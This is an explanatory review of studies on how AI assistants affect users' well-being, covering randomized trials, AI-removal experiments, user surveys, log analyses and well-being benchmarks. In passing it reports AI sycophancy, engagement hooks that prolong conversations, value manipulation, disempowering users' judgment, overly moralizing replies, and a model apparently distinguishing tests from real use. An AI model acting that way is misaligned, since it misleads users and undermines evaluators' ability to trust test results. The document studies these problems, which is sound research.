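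Even personalized advice did no better than talking about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues think it probably reduced the harm of dwelling on a problem but didn't add a benefit of its own.

They also checked whether the averages hid people who got worse. By the follow-up, between about 6% and 8% of participants had moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, or had become noticeably worse. The rates were similar in every group, including the one that talked about hobbies. Without a control group, someone could easily have blamed the advice for these cases. But the trial was too small to detect a harm that affects one user in a thousand. It also had a safeguard that ordinary products may lack, a second model that checked each reply and blocked those that looked harmful. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply.

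### Choosing what to compare the assistant with

The hobby group spent as much time talking with the model as the other participants did, so it is a good control for testing whether discussing a problem helps more than a friendly chat, but not for testing whether people should talk to an assistant at all.

A company testing the evening messages about dining would face the same choice of control group. If the control group got no messages, the trial would measure the effect of the whole feature, including the irritation of one more notification. If the control group got a nightly total of their spending but no suggestion, it would measure what the suggestion adds. If they got the same suggestion without any reference to their own accounts, it would measure the effect of personalization. The same feature could look useful in one of these trials and useless in another, and both results could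 be correct.

### Repeated exposure and personalization

A single conversation also doesn't represent everyday use of an assistant well. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), had 992 people talk with a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the model had no information about the participants at the start of each day. For another, it received summaries of the previous days' conversations. For the third, it received a profile that another model had written from a long survey the participants had filled in beforehand.

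Most changes over the week occurred in all three groups. Participants felt closer to the model each day, rated it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Neither kind of personalization detectably affected closeness, competence or usefulness. If everyone had been given a model with memory, comparing Monday with Friday would have made memory appear to cause changes that also occurred without it.

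Akbulut and colleagues attribute the shared changes to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but they didn't randomize exposure, since no group went without the conversations. People may also warm to the model because they're getting used to the task, or because those who dislike it drop out. (Just under 10% of those who started didn't finish.)

After the first session, both personalized groups were less willing to take the model's advice than the group without personalization. The researchers suggest that a model that seems to know too much too soon can feel presumptuous. That can't fully explain the memory group's result, because the model had nothing to remember on the first day. Its instructions did differ, however, because they already told it how to personalize, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain the gap. The survey group's willingness then grew faster, closing about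 half of its gap with the group without personalization by the fifth day.

Participants who used the model with memory also disclosed more personal information in their messages as the week went on, and the increase was steeper than in the group without personalization. But when asked, they didn't describe their conversations as deeper or more intimate, so an evaluator who relied only on questionnaires would have missed the increase.

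The finding most relevant to welfare is that, by the end of the week, participants in the memory group and the group without personalization were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than at the start. The survey group didn't show the same drop for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that advice based on survey answers feels more machine-like, so people are less inclined to substitute it for a friend's, but nobody has tested this explanation. The results include no general measure of well-being, so they can't show whether anyone's week went better or worse.

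These results don't necessarily contradict the UK trial, where personalization made people more likely to follow advice, because the two trials measured different things. Akbulut and colleagues asked people after each session how willing they felt to follow the advice, while Luettgau and colleagues asked weeks later what people had done. The UK model also had the participant's answers to questions about the problem they discussed, which are probably more useful to an adviser than a general profile.

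### A month with warmer and colder models

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a longer trial to find out what happens when a model acts as though it seeks a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or asking to hear more. They controlled this behavior precisely with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behavior in one direction. Adding the full vector to Llama 3.1 70B made the model as warm as possible, subtracting it made the model cold and formal, and smaller amounts gave versions in between.

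For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. In a separate trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell and ratings of the cold ones rose. People did not find the warm versions more helpful at any stage. A developer who compared these versions in a one-day test, as many rating systems do, would have overestimated how much users would like the warm ones later.

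The results for attachment were different. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Relationship-seeking versions raised this sadness by an average of 6 points out of 100. It grew over the month, and faster with these versions, mostly because of the final week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same weeks, people felt less and less understood by the model. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking, a pattern psychologists know from addiction research, though the effects here were mild.

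Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve participants' psychological or social health. Relationship-seeking versions also left people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, so the company's logs would have suggested the product was doing well. Moderately warm models were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. Among 100 models scored on the same scale, the typical 2025 release was already somewhat warm.

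The trial also varied whether the model had access to earlier conversations. This access had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it also had no effect on social and emotional health, but it did make people see the model more as a friend than as a tool.

Warmth can turn into flattery, and the harm from flattery may build up over time. Cheng and colleagues' experiments measured how a sycophantic adviser affected people's view of a single conflict. According to Akbulut and colleagues, a longer study by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that repeated exposure to sycophantic advice decreased people's satisfaction with their human interactions.

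### Heavy users of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, shows that a trial's conclusion can easily change with the choice of analysis. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

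The first version of the paper reported that people who used voice ended up less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, after controlling for time spent with it. But the mode affected how much time people spent, which was about 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. An analysis at five minutes a day therefore compares fairly light users of voice with fairly heavy users of text. These may be different kinds of people, and random assignment no longer ensures that they are similar.

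The abstract of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time spent with other people, dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, but this is a correlation.

The correlation between heavier chatbot use and worse outcomes may partly run the other way, since someone having a lonely month has more reason to talk to a chatbot. Fang and colleagues controlled for how lonely participants were at the start, but not for what happened to them afterward. In the UK trial, people who acted on the chatbot's advice did better than those who didn't. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot and whether to follow its advice, so neither result is good evidence of how an assistant affects its users.

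### Does talking to a chatbot relieve loneliness?

Every participant in the trials described so far talked to an AI model. Trials on loneliness more often include people who didn't, and their results conflict.

It is fairly well established that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness right afterward, but less clear whether repeated conversations reduce loneliness over time. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, found that chatting with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. In an experiment described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), new university students spent two weeks texting a chatbot, texting an unfamiliar first-year student, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot than after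 writing in the journal, but after two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely. The chatbot had expressed more empathy than the human partners did. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, 296 students took part, and the researchers had designed the chatbot around findings from relationship science.

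A trial of a well-being app called Flourish had results more favorable to AI. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to get the app for six weeks or go on a waiting list. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks how users feel, then suggests an activity, such as paying someone a compliment or going for a walk. By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 standard deviations. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but slightly faster among students with the app. Depression, anxiety and stress didn't change detectably.

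These findings deserve somewhat less weight because two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares, although researchers without such ties led the recruitment and data collection. The evidence is also weaker than the list of benefits suggests. For each of the six main outcomes that improved relative to the waiting list, chance alone would produce a trend as strong 2% to 5% of the time, and the researchers tested several other outcomes that didn't improve.

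By contrast, the largest trial had harmful effects. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The people who had the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, felt more depressed and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that they also enjoyed the conversations, and gives the sample size as 12,365.

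Before collecting the final data, Fréget and colleagues set out the possible explanations in their pre-analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). Daily conversations with AI could help people sort out their feelings or keep them brooding, and could give them the confidence to see friends or take the place of friends. The results fit brooding and replacement better. The researchers also planned to ask people how much they would want to be paid to give up AI for a week, and noted that this amount could rise even if their well-being didn't. If so, a study of willingness to accept would find a benefit in the same people whose answers to the well-being questions showed they were worse off.

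However, the design can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the assignment. The treated group had to think about their experiences, feelings and concerns every day for a month, and the control group had no equivalent task. Keeping a diary might have caused some of the same brooding. The researchers also never saw the conversations, and participants reported for themselves how many days they had one.

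### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | People | Length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One chat, follow-up at 2–3 weeks | Chat about a hobby | Well-being −0.09 right after, −0.02 (no clear difference) later |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 5 days | Same advice without personalization | Closeness +0.03 SD (memory) and +0.08 SD (survey), neither clear |
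| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Colder versions; one chat only | Sadness at parting +6 points out of 100; no benefit to psychosocial health |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other modes and topics | No significant effect on loneliness or time with people |
| UBC News | 296 | 2 weeks | Journal; texting a student | Loneliness fell only with the student |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 | 6 weeks | Waiting list | Positive feelings +0.33 SD; loneliness fell slightly faster |
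| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Usual behavior | More loneliness, less life satisfaction; design could detect 0.06 SD |

SD stands for standard deviation. The effects are measured on different scales, so the last column is only a guide to their direction and rough size.

The choice of control group seems to explain much of the difference in results. The two trials that found a lasting change in general well-being, one positive and one negative, both compared an AI with no assigned activity. Their results therefore include every effect of being in the treated group, such as knowing that a well-being app is meant to help, while students on a waiting list know that they are missing out. Trials that compared one AI conversation with another removed most of these influences and found little or no effect after a few weeks, apart from the small effect of personalization in the UK.

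The trials also differ in how small an effect they could detect. With 486 people, a simple comparison of two halves can reliably detect a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations, while Fréget and colleagues planned a trial that could detect 0.06. On a ten-point scale of life satisfaction where answers have a standard deviation of 2, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations is about an eighth of a point. The French result could therefore be real and still be much too small for the app trial to detect. A harm of that size would matter a good deal across a billion users, even if it mattered little to each of them.

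The students' chatbot was purpose-built, like the app, but it didn't reduce loneliness, so being purpose-built doesn't by itself explain why the app helped. The app differed by sending people away from the screen. It took students roughly 5 to 20 minutes a week, and many of its suggestions involved other people. The French participants spent time on a personal conversation every day, and their instructions didn't direct them toward anyone else. This difference may explain the results, but no trial has tested it by running the same chatbot with and without such suggestions, which would be easy to do.

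Much of the remaining difference between results comes from what was measured and when. Nearly all the positive results are for how people felt during a conversation or just after it, while measures of how they were doing weeks later mostly show little or no change. The French participants enjoyed conversations that left them lonelier, and the students' mood improved but their loneliness didn't change. An evaluation that stopped at the end of the chat would count both as successes.

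Most of these trials also told people to talk to an AI, often about subjects the researchers had picked. Someone who turns to an assistant because a rent payment has bounced may benefit far more than someone meeting a daily quota, or may come to rely on it more. To study people who already use assistants by choice, researchers can take the assistant away temporarily, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*.

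## Removing the assistant, and surveying its users

A trial that introduces people to an assistant can measure the effects of starting to use one, but not the effects of relying on one for years. A long-term user may have stopped asking a colleague to look over important emails, and may have forgotten how to set up a household budget in a spreadsheet. Such a trial also has to recruit people who don't already use an assistant, and they are a shrinking and increasingly unusual group. *What is Generative AI Worth?* cites an estimate that 56% of American adults used generative AI by late 2025.

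In a removal experiment, researchers recruit people who already use a product for their own reasons and pay a random group of them to stop for a while. The experiment measures what people with their present habits gain and lose by going without the product, which isn't just the reverse of the effect of adopting it. Someone whose spreadsheet skills have faded will find the first two weeks without an assistant harder than if they had never had one, and a lapsed friendship may take longer than two weeks to revive.

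### The Facebook experiment

Economists first used this design to study social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The median answer was about $100 and the mean about $180. Among users who wanted less than $102, the researchers paid a random group to deactivate and let the rest keep using Facebook.

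The people who left spent less time online. They watched more television alone, but also saw more of their family and friends. Their reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they became less politically polarized. They knew less about the news, which counts as a loss if well-being is defined by an objective list that includes knowledge.

After the four weeks, the researchers again asked participants how much they would need to be paid to stay off Facebook for another four. Those who had been off it asked for up to 14% less than the control group, and they used Facebook less once they were free to return. This suggests that the usual method of valuing an app, by the payment people want for giving it up, somewhat overstates its value. The correction is modest, since taking 14% off the $180 average still leaves about $155.

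The reason the price fell is less clear. People may have missed Facebook less than they expected, in which case the lower price is better informed. Or the break may have weakened a habit and so changed their tastes, and then neither price is obviously the right one.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI assistants between May and July 2026. Their 625 participants were Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day with it. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared dealt with relationships or personal reflection.

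| Effect of two weeks without AI, in standard deviations | During the two weeks | Two weeks after they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Emotional state | No clear difference | +0.08, not clear |
| Broader psychological well-being | No clear difference | +0.07, not clear |
| Feeling competent | No clear difference | +0.18 |
| Feeling autonomous | No clear difference | +0.18 |
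| Social support | +0.10 | – |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | – |

A drop of 0.10 standard deviations would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The reported p-values imply a 95% range from about −0.19 to −0.01 during the experiment and from −0.30 to −0.03 at the follow-up. These ranges are wide and overlap, so the effect didn't necessarily grow after people went back to AI.

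Zhao and colleagues found no effects on mood, but this is weak evidence that there were none. They sized their sample to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the one they found for loneliness. At the follow-up, the estimated range for the effect on emotional state was roughly −0.07 to +0.22, and a gain as large as the one from quitting Facebook falls well within that range.

The loneliness result is more believable because participants without AI also reported more social interactions than the control group in daily surveys. That gap widened over the two weeks, while working hours showed no detectable change. When asked at the end how their social lives had changed, 42% described an improvement and another 42% little or no change. About 8% mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked AI, such as a recipe from a relative or project ideas from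 a colleague. The French trial by Fréget and colleagues is consistent with this, since adults told to have more AI conversations became lonelier.

Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but daily time spent with AI made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long-term users have built AI more deeply into their routines. That may be right, but the researchers did not randomize account age, and people who signed up early probably differ from later users in other ways.

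The experiment has several weaknesses. The first is that it left out many of the people with the most to lose. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and only 1,250 of the 7,900 people screened met all the conditions. A freelancer who would lose a client without AI wouldn't have agreed to that price, and neither would a blind user who depends on an assistant to describe photographs.

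Blinding was impossible because participants knew whether they were using ChatGPT. People who give it up for two weeks while answering questions about friends and loneliness may guess what the researchers expect, and perhaps make more of an effort to see people. Asking the control group to stop for one day helps a little, since both groups then take part in an experiment about going without AI. But the treatment group also earned an $80 bonus for complying, while the control group earned only $5.71. The extra $74 can pay for an evening out with friends, and the design can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of going without AI.

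The two groups also dropped out at different rates. At the end of the experiment, 86% of the treatment group and 74% of the control group answered the survey. Only 442 people answered the follow-up two weeks later, 76% of the treatment group and 66% of the control group. If contented members of the control group were the most likely to drop out, those who remained would look lonelier than the full group. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the end-of-experiment results to account for who had left and got similar estimates, but reweighting corrects only for differences they had measured. The gains in competence and autonomy deserve the most caution, because they appeared only at the follow-up.

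Cheating probably pulled the estimates toward zero. A browser extension blocked the websites of common assistants and could detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but it could not detect Gemini use on a phone. About 19% of the treatment group who finished the experiment had broken the rules, according to the extension's records or their own reports.

### What people want for giving up AI

People demand a lot of money to give up AI, which may seem odd if life without it is slightly less lonely. In March 2026, *What is Generative AI Worth?* asked each of 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. It used the share of users who refused each amount to estimate willingness to accept (WTA), the least a person would take to give something up.

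The mean value per user was $124.50 a month, but the median was only about $11. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. A July 2026 update puts the total at $183 billion. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, but there were more users.

The mean is far above the median because 12% of users refused even $500. Counted at exactly $500 each, they contribute $60 to the mean, about half of it. They are also the people least likely to enter an experiment that pays $40 a week (about $170 a month). Much of the measured value of AI therefore comes from people whose loneliness Zhao and colleagues couldn't have studied.

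The question was also hypothetical, and a respondent who turned down $200 in a survey might accept it if offered real cash. On the other hand, the $500 cap lowers the estimate. The paper states that the total isn't a full account of welfare, since it omits harms such as addiction and lost expertise.

Even a single person can put a high price on an assistant and be a little lonelier for using it. For example, an assistant might save a user six hours a month, worth $20 each, but replace two conversations with colleagues that the user would have valued at $15 each.

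| Dollars a month | User who notices the lost conversations | User who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 120 | 120 |
| Conversations lost | −30 | −30 |
| What the assistant is worth | 90 | 90 |
| What the user asks for giving it up | 90 | 120 |

Both users are a little lonelier with the assistant but better off overall. The user who doesn't notice the lost conversations overvalues the assistant by $30. After two weeks of chatting with colleagues again, that user might ask for less, as the people who left Facebook did.

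Many real users probably resemble the one who doesn't notice. They have no record of conversations that never happened, and people misjudge even much plainer effects, such as how much a reminder email will help them. An experiment that asked users their price for giving up AI, both before and after removing it, would give some idea of how large the error is. Part of that price may also reflect the disadvantage of being the only person without AI, the trap that the students on TikTok described.

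### Surveys linked to usage data

A company can study far more users, at much lower cost, by surveying them and matching their answers to its logs. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. It asked about their life satisfaction and relationships, how capable they felt, and how well they knew their own minds.

Anthropic found that minutes, active days and number of conversations on Claude.ai barely correlated with any of the four measures, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed summary on a Chinese technology site. People who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, more heavily were slightly more satisfied with their lives, but people with high incomes may both use it more and have more to be satisfied about.

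A correlation near zero doesn't mean that the assistant has no effect. Imagine a user who turns to it more in bad weeks, and who feels one point better for each hour of help:

| | Good week | Bad week |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being without the assistant, out of 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Hours of use | 1 | 3 |
| Benefit from use | +1 | +3 |
| Well-being in the survey | 8 | 8 |

The survey would show no relationship between use and well-being, even though the assistant helped every time. It would show the same if the assistant did harm and people used it more in good weeks.

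The clearest pattern in Anthropic's data was that what it calls intentionality, meaning whether people use AI deliberately and feel in control of it, correlated with self-knowledge (0.36), relationships (0.29), capability (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17). The square of each correlation is the share of variation the two measures have in common, which is 13% for self-knowledge and 3% for life satisfaction.

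The data don't show that using AI more deliberately would help people. People who are generally sure of themselves will tend to agree both that they control their AI use and that they know what they believe. When Anthropic allowed for people's habit of rating themselves highly on everything, the links with capability and life satisfaction weakened, though the other two links held up fairly well. Age is another possible explanation, since average intentionality rose from 3.54 out of 5 among people aged 18 to 24 to 4.50 among those 65 and over. Causation could also run the other way. Anthropic suggests that people who feel disconnected may be quicker to open an AI app instead of asking a friend. Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the study can't settle any of this.

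Surveying the same people twice removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as temperament, but not of other events between the surveys. Average capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 over the six months, and by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24. It was the only one of the four measures to change significantly. Changes in Claude use didn't explain the decline. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which can make anyone feel less capable. Anthropic had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, which might have shown the same decline.

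The follow-up also reached only 28% of the original participants. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* that critics objected that Anthropic wrote its own questions when validated scales were available. He also mentions a Harvard-led study in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to have moderate depression. That result has the same limitation, because depression may lead people to use AI more.

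The study's interviews about skills may be its most useful part for judging assistants. Among 535 users, 80% said they had improved a skill or gained one, and 15% said one had deteriorated. But 69% of the descriptions of new skills involved depending on AI, compared with 39% for improvements to skills people already had. Users who had handed a skill over to AI, or let it fade, also didn't rate their overall capability significantly lower than other people rated theirs. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic's explanation is that people may now count AI's abilities as part of their own.

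If so, a user could feel confident about budgeting but be unable to do it without the assistant. Whether that matters depends on how likely the user is to lose the assistant and on whether independence is good for its own sake. A survey can't measure the user's ability to budget alone, so the evaluator would have to turn off the assistant and ask the user to budget for a month of bills.

### What the logs contain

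Companies can also analyze the conversations directly. OpenAI did this in a 2025 study of emotional use, part of a joint project that also included the trial by Fang and colleagues and is described in MIT Media Lab's *openai mit research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*. OpenAI used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. A company that checked only its average user would miss this group. As with the heavy users in that trial, though, the dependence may have come before the heavy use.

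Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) summarizes *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how often Claude might undermine people's own judgment in 1.5 million conversations by distorting their beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude might write an entire message to a user's partner, which the user then sends unchanged. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, and severe potential for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Although these rates are low, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

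Users tended to rate such conversations more favorably than average, but neither their ratings nor these rates measure harm. Few users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the log ends when the conversation does, so a user who sent the message and lost the relationship may never come back to report it. The logs also don't show what would have happened without Claude. Someone who arrives convinced that their neighbors are spying on them might have stayed convinced anyway.

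Anthropic also finds that the potential for disempowerment appears to be increasing. This could be due to changes in Claude's behavior, in who uses it, or in what they discuss with it. The mix of conversations can have a large effect on such measurements. In the company's well-being study, women received clearly sycophantic replies more often than men in the spring of 2026, by 6.1 percentage points when averaged by user, but the gap fell to 2.3 points after adjusting for the type of conversation.

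### One nudge inside a whole assistant

People who give up ChatGPT for two weeks lose any reminders it was sending them, but they also lose its help with recipes, cover letters and code. The surveys and prices likewise cover the whole assistant. A nudge can even have the opposite effect from the assistant that delivers it. For example, an assistant might leave its users slightly lonelier overall by answering questions they would have put to friends, even if its suggestions to call a relative make them less lonely. Removing the assistant would reveal only the net effect.

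A company also can't measure the value of one nudge by comparing what people would pay for the whole assistant with and without it. Suppose the assistant is worth $120 a month to its average user, who would pay $3 a month to stop the evening messages about dining. Without the messages, the assistant would be worth $123. If valuations have a standard deviation of $180, the company would need nearly 60,000 people in each group to detect that $3 difference reliably. It would do much better to ask about the messages alone, as the New York survey did with energy reports.

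A removal experiment can be just as narrow if the company turns off only the evening messages. The company should then borrow the daily survey from Zhao and colleagues and ask each user how many people they saw that day. A user who gives up restaurants may start eating alone or having friends over for dinner, and their bank statement would look much the same either way.

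## Automated tests and the metrics an evaluation should report

An experiment with real users can take months, so developers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a rule for scoring a model's responses. In most benchmarks for well-being, the model answers a message from a simulated or past user, and a second AI model, called the judge, grades the answer against written criteria. These tests need no live users, so a company can repeat them for every new model.

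### What the tests score

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested whether assistants support people's capacity to shape their own future. They wrote rules for grading six behaviors, such as correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user, and had a model generate 500 test messages for each. Every answer starts with 10 points, and the judge, OpenAI's o3, deducts points for listed faults. For example, an assistant loses seven points if a student asks for help working out a statistics problem and it simply gives the solution. Average scores across 25 models ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation.

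The test of value manipulation most resembles the Friday dinners case. A user who cares a great deal about something odd, such as palindromes, must choose between it and a conventional benefit such as money. A model scores well if it respects the user's priority rather than steering them toward the conventional benefit. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on this behavior, at 25%. A budgeting assistant that steered users this way would talk people out of dinners they were right to value.

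HumaneBench tests how easily instructions can make an AI model act against its user's interests. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports that the benchmark's developer, Building Humane Technology, gave 15 models 800 scenarios and graded them on eight principles, including respect for the user's attention and long-term well-being. By default, all 15 behaved acceptably on most of the principles. When the instructions told them to disregard the principles, only four still behaved acceptably: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The business that deploys an assistant writes its instructions, so a good default score is weak evidence of how the assistant will treat that business's customers.

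The Flourishing AI Benchmark applies an objective list theory of welfare. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,229 questions, which cover character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have a correct answer, and AI judges acting as experts in each area grade the rest. An answer about money can also receive a grade for its effect on, say, relationships. The overall score is a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. For example, scores of 90 and 40 have an ordinary average of 65 but a geometric mean of 60.

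The top score in the first results, from July 2025, was 72 out of 100. By June 2026 the best models scored 83 or 84, according to Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026). Gloo, the technology company behind the benchmark, works with churches and also grades models from a Christian point of view. All 36 models scored lower by that standard, some by much more than others. GPT-5 Mini fell 4 points, from 82 to 78, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell 19. Which model appears best for people therefore depends partly on who chooses the criteria.

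*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far and draws on 26 benchmarks, including versions of these three. A model played teenage and adult users in conversations of up to six turns, pressing the assistant toward a particular failure. As with HumaneBench, an AI judge graded the assistants and people checked some of its grades. In 48,540 conversations with ten models, the assistants showed the desired behavior 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful behavior 53.1% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on both measures (75.1% and 68.4%), and DeepSeek V4 Flash did worst (59.2% and 29.8%).

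Some of the lowest scores were for behavior that matters in a nudge. On one criterion, the assistants avoided encouraging the user to come back or keep talking only 1.7% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated user was weighing a job offer in a more expensive city. GPT-5.6 Terra first helped the user compare the options, but when the user got frustrated and demanded an answer, it wrote, "Turn down this offer."

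The MIT Media Lab publishes the results as an "AI Nutrition Label" that gives each model letter grades. GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B− overall but a D− for promoting agency. A company choosing a model for a budgeting assistant should not rely on the overall grade alone, because models that ranked higher on everything else tended to rank lower on helpful financial behavior. Terra, the overall winner, passed 29 of 54 financial conversations, while two models near the bottom of the overall table passed 34 each. The five-conversation gap could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to expect Terra to be the best financial adviser.

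Simulated users may not write as real ones do, so *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from messages people had sent to ChatGPT. It uses 322 as written and others that models rewrote, 969 in all. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, checked the answers against nine rules, including bans on unsolicited flattery and on "engagement hooks" that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. Of 26 models, Grok 4.7 had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8% of checks. GPT-6 Astra broke the rules in 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%, although both outscore Grok 4.7 on general ability. Letting one of the models think for longer before answering made almost no difference.

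Developers also run their own tests, and some publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic has described tests of Claude's sycophancy and of how it handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. It reports that Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on evaluations that include user well-being, and that Claude Mythos 5.1's results were mixed compared with its predecessor's. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging or moralizing. A budgeting assistant could make either mistake, by praising every purchase or by criticizing reasonable ones.

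Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that developers rarely report how their leading models perform on responsible-AI benchmarks.

### How reliable the grades are

AI judges agree with people reasonably well, partly because people don't agree very well with each other. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 crowdworkers grade a sample of answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3 scored 0.58 against the workers' average grade, while a typical worker scored 0.32 against the average of the others. In ImpactBench, the judge matched the majority of outside experts in 83% of cases, but only four criteria had enough overlapping reviews for that comparison. The experts thought the example conversations were an adequate test of the criterion in only 20 of 33 assessments.

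ImpactBench's judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models under test. It came second on both counts, behind Terra, another OpenAI model. That may be a coincidence, but judges from other companies would be a useful check. Huang and colleagues ran that check with judges from OpenAI and Google, and the ranking barely changed.

Scores can also change even when nothing else should have. Gloo ran the same test on five models in December 2025 and again in June 2026. Two of them, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 235B, fell from 83 to 79. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the character questions with fixed answers dropped from 83% to 37%. GPT OSS 120B scored zero on several faith questions in December and in the 70s and 80s in June. Gloo suspects that the judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, may have changed without notice, but that couldn't explain the drop on questions with fixed answers. Whatever the cause, a company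 whose score rose four points after an update couldn't be confident that the update had improved anything.

Even the broadest findings depend on the design of the test. In the October 2026 results, every model was better at showing helpful behavior than at avoiding harmful behavior. What appears to be an earlier round of ImpactBench results, covering 14 models, showed the opposite pattern, with every model better at avoiding harm by 3.9 to 21.6 percentage points. The models differed between the rounds, but it's hard to believe that the pattern reversed across the whole industry from one generation to the next.

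Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity seems to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behavior, but larger effects would be a serious problem for every test in this group.

### Whether scores predict how people fare

Nobody appears to have shown that people end up better off when they use a model that scores higher on any of these benchmarks. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call their criteria proxies for human impact, and add that their failure rates come from stress tests and don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues say that a violation marks a behavior that earlier research links to risk, not a demonstrated harm. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomized trials as a next step.

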